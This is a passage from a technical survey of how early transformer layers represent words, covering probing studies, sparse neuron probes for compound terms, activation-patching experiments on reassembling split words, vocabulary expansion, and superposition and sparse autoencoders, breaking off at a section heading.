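Early work with probes suggested that properties appear in a fixed order. Tenney and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. As *Derivational Probing* (2025) recounts, they calculated an "expected layer" for each property, roughly the average depth at which the probe's score improves. The order resembled the steps in traditional language software, which identifies parts of speech, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. *Derivational Probing* objects that a layer's overall accuracy on a task doesn't show how the model builds a particular structure.

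Word identity can also distort comparisons between layers. In ELMo, a linear probe for part of speech scored slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute the first layer's higher accuracy to word identity, which is easier to read from that layer and gives the probe an advantage unrelated to grammar.

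Recent findings on decoder models such as GPT-2, which read only from left to right, differ from those of the BERT studies. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including GPT-2 small, large and XL. They predicted each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms like "walk" and "walked". In English, linear probes predicted inflection with about 90 to 100% accuracy at every depth. Accuracy on lexemes started between 80 and 100% and fell in later layers, more gradually in the smaller decoders than in models like BERT.

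Selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6 (40 to 60 points) for inflection, but close to zero at all depths for lexemes. Li and Subramani conclude that the early accuracy on lexemes mostly reflects surface correlations. However, the control is harsh for lexemes, because naming a lexeme requires recognizing the word, which is also all that the control task requires. A probe that is good at one task will therefore tend to be good at the other. Li and Subramani add that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that most errors involve rare words, so task difficulty could explain part of the gap.

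Part of speech does not seem to appear at a particular layer either. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) decoded it from the outputs of sparse autoencoders and found that the choice of layer made no drastic difference. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) compared the geometry of tokens with their grammatical categories and found that function words such as "the" and "of" separate from other words early in the network in BERT, GPT-2 and larger decoders.

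Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tracked token identity across the layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They trained a linear map at each layer to bring the activation close to the embedding of the token it came from. Their probes identified tokens most accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped in the middle. Rizwan and colleagues warn against describing depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

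Probes can recover a good deal of grammatical information from the token embeddings, before the first layer. The clearest change in the early layers is that the token's identity becomes harder to recover.

### Neurons that detect compound words

An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of a vector, so its success doesn't show where in the layer the information is. Gurnee and colleagues used $k$-sparse probes, which can use at most $k$ neurons:

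$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \text{loss}(w, b) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries in } w$$

These probes used the activations of MLP neurons after the nonlinear function. Because that function acts on each neuron separately, an individual neuron is more likely to be meaningful on its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Choosing which neurons to probe is hard because one layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048, which gives about 1.4 billion possible groups of three. One shortcut is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature, keep the $k$ neurons with the largest difference, and train the probe on those. A slower method searches for the best group. A probe's F1 score is high only if it finds most real cases of the feature and raises few false alarms. With one neuron, the shortcut had an average F1 of 0.832 and the search 0.831. With eight, the scores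 were 0.890 and 0.902, but the search took 53 seconds instead of 0.3. Eight neurons chosen at random scored 0.755, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that a neuron is special.

The seven models had 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The last two are too large to count as small. The features included grammar, programming languages and facts about people, but the clearest evidence about early layers comes from 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words.

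The dataset for each term had about 2,000 short passages ending in the full term, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by something else. The probe's only input was the activations at the last token. This design makes it hard for a probe to score well from the identity of the last token alone. For a term ending in "security", a probe that classified every passage ending in that word as positive would find all 2,000 passages with the full term but also produce 4,000 false positives, for an F1 of 0.5.

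Many single neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly on these passages, but on ordinary text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in the second layer of Pythia-70M responded to "prime factors", but when Gurnee and colleagues recorded its responses to 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest were to parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have labelled it a detector of German word fragments and missed most of what it does.

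Individually unreliable neurons can form a reliable detector when their activations are added. Suppose each of three neurons responds with strength 1 to "social security" and to its own separate set of other phrases. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and 1 for any of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

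This is an example of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works well for two-token phrases because only one can end at a given position, so two phrase detectors never need to be active at once.

The weights offered indirect support. In an idealized model, $n$ mutually exclusive features share two dimensions by sitting at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$. A detector with bias $b$ gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for all others if

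$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}$$

For 5 features, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 and $b$ about −0.45, while for 100 features they are about 22.5 and −506. Heavy sharing should therefore produce large input weights and large negative biases. In all seven models, Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern most strongly in roughly the first quarter of the layers. They concede that the calculation describes storage in the residual stream, not computation by neurons, and that something else could cause the pattern.

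In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons detected compound terms better than the 50 best directions from a random set. This suggests that the model builds its phrase detectors from small groups of neurons, although a direction combining several neurons describes each phrase better than any single neuron does.

In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron in Pythia-70M to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

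### Results by model size

Gurnee and colleagues also varied $k$ from 256 down to 1 for every feature and model. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the trend depended on the feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while those of part of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models seemed to have the most concentrated representations.

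Their explanation is that larger models learn rarer features but can also split one feature into several. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model's representation is more detailed.

These results come from whichever layer gave the best score for each feature, so they are not measurements of the first layers. The stable results for part of speech and compound words are still encouraging for research on base-level representations in small models. But all seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so the results may not hold for other designs.

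Later researchers have used the paper by Gurnee and colleagues mainly as evidence about how models represent features. Franco and colleagues cite it among the studies showing that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, although Gurnee and colleagues described the evidence for this view as slim in 2023. Their suggestion that early layers merge tokens into phrases agrees with Busigin and Pinter's later results on split words.

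### Information the model may not use

A model may never use the information that a probe finds. Li and Subramani tried to go further by pushing activations from one inflection towards another, for example from "-ed" to "-ing". In most models, even moderate pushes changed the predicted inflection, but that prediction came from their own linear probe. The experiment shows that a few directions separate inflections, but not whether the model's next word would change. Gurnee and colleagues did test the model's behaviour, by removing single neurons that seemed to represent facts about people, such as gender and occupation. This had very little effect on the model's answers.

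One way to connect a probe to behaviour is amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe. It removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$ and lets the model continue from the result:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another, so researchers repeat the process. Removal can also damage other information. Near the input, part of speech is closely tied to token identity, so erasing part of speech could also erase information about which token is present, and the model might get worse simply because of that loss.

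Probes are also limited to properties that someone has labelled, and a model's categories may not match those labels. In the ninth layer of Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to every passive verb in their data, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. This combination is not a standard grammatical category. A linear probe may also appear to find a single "red triangle" feature when the model represents only "red" and "triangle" and the probe adds them together.

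Low probe accuracy is no easier to interpret than high accuracy, because accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly a property shapes the representation. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence's activations were closer to those of a paraphrase than to those of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The sentence with similar words was closer most often in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to decode.

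## How early layers assemble words: evidence from interventions

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change an activation during a run and observe the effect. At the base level, they have done this mostly to study detokenization, the assembly of words that were split into multiple tokens.

### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose the model receives "poor" in two pieces, "po" and "or" (written "po|or" from here on), and a researcher suspects that the attention block in the second layer helps recombine them.

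One test is ablation. The researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with one block's output replaced by zeros. If the result changes, the model was relying on the block. However, the later layers never received an all-zero output from that block in training, so some of the change may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. For this reason, some researchers use the block's average output instead of zeros.

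Activation patching uses a real activation from another run instead. The researcher:

1. runs the model on "po|or" and saves the attention output at "or";
2. runs it on "err|or" and overwrites the attention output at "or" with the saved vector;
3. lets the later layers finish, and measures whether the result has moved towards "poor".

Both runs end in the same token and the researcher changed only one vector, so any shift towards "poor" must come from that vector. A probe cannot show this, because it might decode "poor" from a vector that no later layer uses.

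### Removing whole layers

The coarsest intervention is to delete an entire layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated this test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers, running layer 6 before layer 5, for example. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and in the middle of the network a swap did less harm than a deletion. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many words rather than concentrating it on one.

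From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. Early layers detokenize, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last few suppress unlikely candidates. The boundaries are approximate, and one layer may take part in several stages. The Jacobian lens, a way of translating activations into words, also suggests that layers fall into bands.

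The deletions are weak evidence for the first stage. Lad and colleagues themselves treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. If so, deleting it ruins the representation of single tokens before any assembly could begin. Earlier work cited in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, which are image networks and don't assemble words.

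Attention measurements show that heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and that this preference weakens with depth. One early head in Pythia-2.8B attended most strongly from the last token of a word to its first in words that the tokenizer splits into four, such as "refurbishments". It showed no such pattern when the last four tokens did not form a word. But an attention pattern shows only which tokens a head attends to, not whether the rest of the network uses the information the head copies.

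### Whole words at the last piece

A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the model can first combine all the pieces of a word at the position of the last piece. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at that position comes to represent the whole word. They used models with six to eight billion parameters, and the figures here are for Llama 2 7B.

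Researchers split words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca|ts". At each layer they checked which of the model's input embeddings was closest to the vector at the last piece. From about layer 8 it was usually the embedding of the original word, and the share of such matches peaked at over 80% around layer 15. When they introduced typos instead, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

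Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a patching method that uses the model to interpret its own activations. They inserted the vector from each word's last token, as if it were an ordinary embedding, into a prompt to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may have no unified representation of these words, or this prompt may just not elicit it.

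To find out where the whole-word representation comes from, researchers examined what each MLP adds at the last piece of a word. For words with common endings, such as "eat|ing", they removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word's embedding, about 5% of the layers. The share of words recoverable from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had almost no effect.

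This result is partly circular, because the same comparison with the embeddings both selected the outputs to remove and measured the damage. A second test avoids the problem by measuring behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries:

| Country name | Intervention | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | None | 95% |
| Split in two | None | 88% |
| Split in two | Random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
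| Split in two | MLP outputs resembling the country removed | 41% |

The random removals did some damage, probably by disrupting factual recall in general. The targeted ones did much more, so the model needs these outputs to answer.

They also found that the last piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to 90%. They propose that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon", a stock of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

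### Do the pieces disappear?

If a representation of the whole word replaces those of its tokens, the tokens should become harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024). At every layer, they trained linear probes to identify the current token, the three before it and the next one. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. It also fell at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia, but not at other tokens.

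They turned this pattern into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{self}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n + 1}$$

Each $D$ measures how much the probes' probability for the correct token drops between layers 1 and 9. $D_{\text{self}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ sum the drops for the tokens one and two places before each position in the sequence, where $D_{\text{in}}$ covers tokens in the sequence and $D_{\text{out}}$ covers tokens before it. For example, in "Cal|g|ary", losing "Cal" at the position of "g" raises the score of the whole word but lowers the score of "g|ary".

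Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into likely units. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered for Llama 2 7B, 44.9% were real multi-token words or names, but the method missed most of the words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5% of the recovered sequences were real multi-token words or names, though the output included some longer phrases and pieces of code.

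"Erasure" is a strong word for this evidence. Linear probes can no longer recover the pieces, but the information might remain in another form. The experiments also didn't test whether later layers still use it.

### "Poor" and "error"

None of these studies separates the contribution of attention from that of the MLPs. Busigin and Pinter separated the two by patching between matched words. Their main experiments use Llama 2 7B, with layers numbered from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.

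They first needed a measure of success. For each word, they ran the model once on the single token and once on an artificial split, and compared the vectors at the last position in layer 30, the second-to-last layer:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\, h^{30}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

A canonicity near 1 means that the model is in almost the same state as if the word had not been split. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

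The model doesn't need a split at a meaningful boundary to assemble a word, and such a split sometimes fails. "Sh|own" has a canonicity of 0.96, while "show|n" has only 0.29. After "show|n", the most likely continuation is "ights", as if the "n" had started the word "nights". "Ad|vanced" succeeds and "advance|d" fails in the same way. Busigin and Pinter picked such examples for their large contrasts.

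They then built two sets of pairs, with one successful and one failed split in each pair. In one set, of 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last piece. For example, "po|or" succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err|or" fails with 0.48. The vector at "or" starts identical in both runs, and an MLP takes input only from its own position, so any difference at "or" must originate in information that attention moved from "po" or "err".

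In the other 6,254 pairs, the words share their first piece, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Here attention has almost the same material to copy, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

When Busigin and Pinter patched components of Layer 0 in the pairs that share a last piece, nothing happened. When they replaced the Layer 1 attention output at the "or" of "err|or" with the one from "po|or", the vector in layer 30 moved about halfway to "poor". Over all these pairs, its average similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits themselves reached 0.91, so the patch closed

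$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap. No other single component in any layer had as large an effect.

The patch also changed the model's predictions. The most likely next token matched that of the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%, compared with 3.9% when the attention output came from an unrelated word. The same kind of patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Layer 1 attention therefore matters far more for joining pieces of a word than for relating neighbouring words in general.

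In the pairs that share a first piece, swapping the Layer 1 attention output closed just 1% of the gap. This is unsurprising because the outputs were already nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Swapping the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal from the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

The evidence for the attention step is stronger than for the MLP step. In "fo|lder", the MLP output at the last position carries information about "lder" by itself as well as about any combination with "fo". Moving it into "fo|od" transfers both, so it is unclear how much of the 53% comes from each. Setting the Layer 1 MLP output to zero does show that the model depends on it, since the average canonicity of successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The Layer 0 MLP was about as important, but removing an MLP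 after Layer 3 made little difference.

### What attention sends

Llama 2 7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, but three heads in Layer 1 do most of the word assembly. Patching head 27 closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, well above the 24% total from patching them separately, so they evidently act jointly. Their effect comes almost entirely from the information they copy from the first piece. Changing their attention patterns had a negligible effect.

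The output of the three heads aligns only slightly with the embedding of the whole word, so they do not send the finished word. The average cosine similarity was 0.053, above the magnitude of about 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Busigin and Pinter describe this alignment as a nudge. A stronger nudge towards the right word was associated with higher canonicity, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

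### Lookup or gradual composition?

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the MLP does with this signal. If the MLP stores words in a table of keys and values, the pieces should either match an entry or not. To test this, they multiplied the Layer 1 MLP output at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They found no threshold or step, and take this to rule out a discrete lookup.

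But a lookup could produce the same curve, because the scaling happens after the MLP has finished its work. Suppose that the vector before the MLP is (1, 0), that the MLP retrieves (0, 1) whole from a table, and that the correct word is (1, 1). The sum is then $(1, \alpha)$:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The similarity rises smoothly to a peak at 1 and then falls, although the retrieval was all or nothing. A more informative experiment would be to gradually strengthen the MLP's input and look for a jump in its output.

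The two accounts are also more similar than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve it in more than one layer. Both groups agree that attention acts first and the MLPs are necessary.

### Longer words

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, but not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, that was Layer 2 for words of two pieces, Layer 5 for three, and only Layer 6 for six.

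A word's middle pieces pass information from its first piece to its last. "Ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in the first piece, so "tion" has to receive information about "ant" or "part" from three positions away. Some of it travels through "ic" and "ipa". When Busigin and Pinter copied the residual stream at these middle positions from a failed split into a successful one, canonicity at the last piece dropped. In five-piece words, each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each successive position.

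Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 21% in five-piece words, 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects. When only one position is corrupted, the others partly compensate. Patching one position at a time would therefore underestimate the relay's importance.

### The smallest models and the role of position encoding

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models and found the same order in all of them, with attention first and the MLPs at about the same depth or shortly after. Six of the twelve have fewer than two billion parameters. For two-piece words, the table shows the share of the gap closed by patching the whole stream after Layer 1, and the first layer at which such a patch closed 80%. The last column shows where the first third of the model ends, calculated from the number of layers.

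| Model | Position encoding | Closed after Layer 1 | 80%, two pieces | 80%, three pieces | 80%, four pieces | Last base-level layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
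| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 | 15 |

All six models assemble two-piece words within the base level, but only Pythia-410M does so for four-piece words. In GPT-2 Large, a vector from the tenth layer may belong to a finished two-piece word or to a longer word that the model is still assembling, so researchers studying base-level representations have to allow for both.

Models with rotary encoding assemble words in much earlier layers than those with learned positions. Across all twelve models, two-piece words reached 80% between Layers 1 and 3 with rotary encoding and between Layers 5 and 10 with learned positions. (Busigin and Pinter give a wider range for rotary models in general, one to five layers.) Size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-410M is the smallest of the twelve and reaches 80% earlier than any model with learned positions. Training data and tokenizer don't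 explain it either, since GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo 1.3B share both, but GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, reaches 80% at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5.

BLOOM-7B1, which uses ALiBi to penalize attention to distant tokens, falls in between. It reaches 80% at Layer 5 for two pieces but only at Layer 17 for four.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets a head pick out the previous token directly, whereas a model with learned positions must first work out that two tokens are neighbours from their absolute positions. The weights of GPT-2 small partly fit this idea. Kamoda and colleagues found that its first layer favours the last few tokens but does not single out the previous one.

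The hypothesis remains untested. Twelve existing models differ in many ways at once, and a proper test would require training two models that differ only in how they encode position. The percentages are also not strictly comparable. The splits in each pair had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.30 in Llama 2 7B but by only 0.05 in GPT-Neo, so the gap to close could be much smaller in GPT-Neo.

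The exact split of work between attention and the MLP within Layer 1 cannot carry over to Pythia, because Pythia runs the two in parallel and an MLP can use only what attention has written in earlier layers. This may be why the Pythia models need one more layer than Llama 2 7B to assemble two-piece words.

### Predicting success early

If the early layers determine whether the model assembles a split word, their activations should predict the outcome well before the end of the network. Busigin and Pinter computed the direction from failed to successful splits at Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. It distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own, and a direction computed from words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. With shuffled labels, the score fell to chance.

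A probe trained only on isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. At that depth, the last piece's vector does not yet contain much information about the surrounding text, so it looks similar in both settings. The transferred probe did worse in later layers. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. Pythia-1B had the lowest score for isolated words.

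### Which words and models the evidence covers

The detailed results, including the three heads and the scaling curve, come only from Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter did not test GPT-2 small or any Pythia model below 410 million parameters, and they used only English words.

The more serious restriction is that every word tested also exists as a single token, because canonicity requires an intact version for comparison. In ordinary text, a model rarely has to reassemble such words. It needs detokenization for rare words, technical terms and names, which have no single-token version. Kaplan and colleagues did study words of this kind, but their Patchscopes test shows only that the last piece can represent the whole word, not which heads or MLPs are responsible.

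Canonicity also scores a split word as a failure if the model represents it differently from the intact word, even though the model might still use it correctly.

### Adding new words to the vocabulary

A practical way to test whether the vector at the last piece represents the word is to turn it into a new token. Kaplan and colleagues did this for words that Llama 2 7B could repeat from a single vector. They mapped the vector into the embedding space with a transformation fitted to existing tokens, then briefly trained a further adjustment while the rest of the model stayed frozen. On Arabic Wikipedia, the expanded model predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly, close to the original's 53.5%. When they started instead from the average of the pieces' embeddings, accuracy fell to 21.1%. Across their three datasets, the new tokens shortened the input by 10.5% to 14.5%.

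*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is far larger than a small model. Shorter inputs matter more for languages such as Odia, spoken in eastern India, in which a text needs about ten times as many tokens as its English equivalent despite having a similar number of characters. The last-piece vectors beat other starting points for most languages in non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points on benchmark tests. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the pieces worked best. The last-piece vectors also did poorly for languages that the model does not officially support, as one would expect if it had never learned to assemble their words.

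Mehta and colleagues also found that models assemble parts of words before whole words. For "L|ay|la", the vector at "ay" stood for "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" stood for "Layla" by the fifth. Their method, FragMend, adds such fragments to the vocabulary along with whole words. It produced two to three times as many new tokens as adding whole words alone and encoded Burmese up to three times more efficiently, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

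Mehta and colleagues compared four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on four languages. FragMend generally saved more tokens in the larger models, except the 4B model, which they suspect tended to write out its reasoning instead of repeating the word. They think smaller models are worse at detokenization because they have fewer layers and must fit many languages into fewer parameters. But the repetition test may underrate the smallest models too, because a model's answer can show whether it has assembled a word only if the model follows the instruction to repeat it.

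## What sparse autoencoders find near the input

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, such as a part of speech or a split word, as probing and activation patching do. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each dictionary entry, or latent, responds to. They turned to SAEs because individual neurons can be hard to interpret when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

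### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition arises in networks small enough to draw on paper. The input $x$ is a list of feature values between 0 and 1, many of them zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, $h$, and then reconstructs it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

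Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The bias $b$ holds one learned number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the trained network kept depended on how often they were zero. When they were never zero, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, at the corners of a pentagon.

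When five feature directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart and all other pairs are 144° apart. The entries of $W^\top W$ are therefore 1, cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the readout before the bias is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative readouts to 0, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' false positive readouts. The bias also lowers feature 1's readout to 0.69, but longer directions with a more negative bias can make up for this, as in Gurnee and colleagues' formula for phrase detectors.

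The table shows the output for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers features 1 and 2, which are neighbours, when both are present. But the directions of features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, add up to a short vector that points exactly along feature 2, so the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. No decoder could fix this, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62 produces the same $h$.

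Whether this kind of storage pays off depends on how often such collisions happen. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is present in 33% of inputs and two or more in 8%. If each is present 1% of the time, the figures are 4.8% and 0.1%. Inputs with a single feature thus outnumber the crowded ones by 4 to 1 in the first case and by 49 to 1 in the second. For an input with one feature at a value of 1, the loss splits into two sums:

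$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The sum on the left is the loss from representing features poorly, and the sum on the right is the loss from interference between them. Negative overlaps add no loss because of the ReLU, and with a negative bias, small positive overlaps add none either. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds loss, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

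Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case. Two features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Taking $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers both features unless they occur together, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. But a linear decoder can explain at most half of either feature's variance from $h$, however rare the features are. A linear probe may therefore score low only because reading the feature takes a nonlinear step.

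Token identity is an ideal case for superposition. GPT-2 stores 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, but as with two-token phrases, only one is present at each position, so they never collide in the starting vectors. The overlaps can also be very small. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap among $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, known as the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m(d - 1)}}$$

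For GPT-2 small this comes to about 0.036. The real embeddings are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows how much room there is. Collisions become possible once attention copies information about other tokens into a position.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to undo this compression when nobody knows the features in advance. In the standard version, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of latent strengths $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

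$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. Each direction's length is fixed because an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

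The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary contains the five corner directions and only feature 1 is present. Latent 1 with a strength of 1 reconstructs the activation perfectly, but so do latents 2 and 5 with a strength of 1.62 each, because their directions add up to a vector along feature 1. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the correct description and $3.24\lambda$ for the other, so training pushes the SAE towards the correct one. When features 1 and 3 are present together, however, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the correct description and only $0.62\lambda$ for an incorrect one, latent 2 with a strength of 0.62. The SAE will get this case wrong, as the toy network does.

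The L1 penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be. If a single latent's true strength is 1, the strength $f$ that minimizes $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $1 - \lambda/2$. Many newer SAEs avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the others to zero, and needs no penalty on strength.

The training loss has no term for meaning, or even for how the model uses its activations. People or language models label each latent afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active.

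### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

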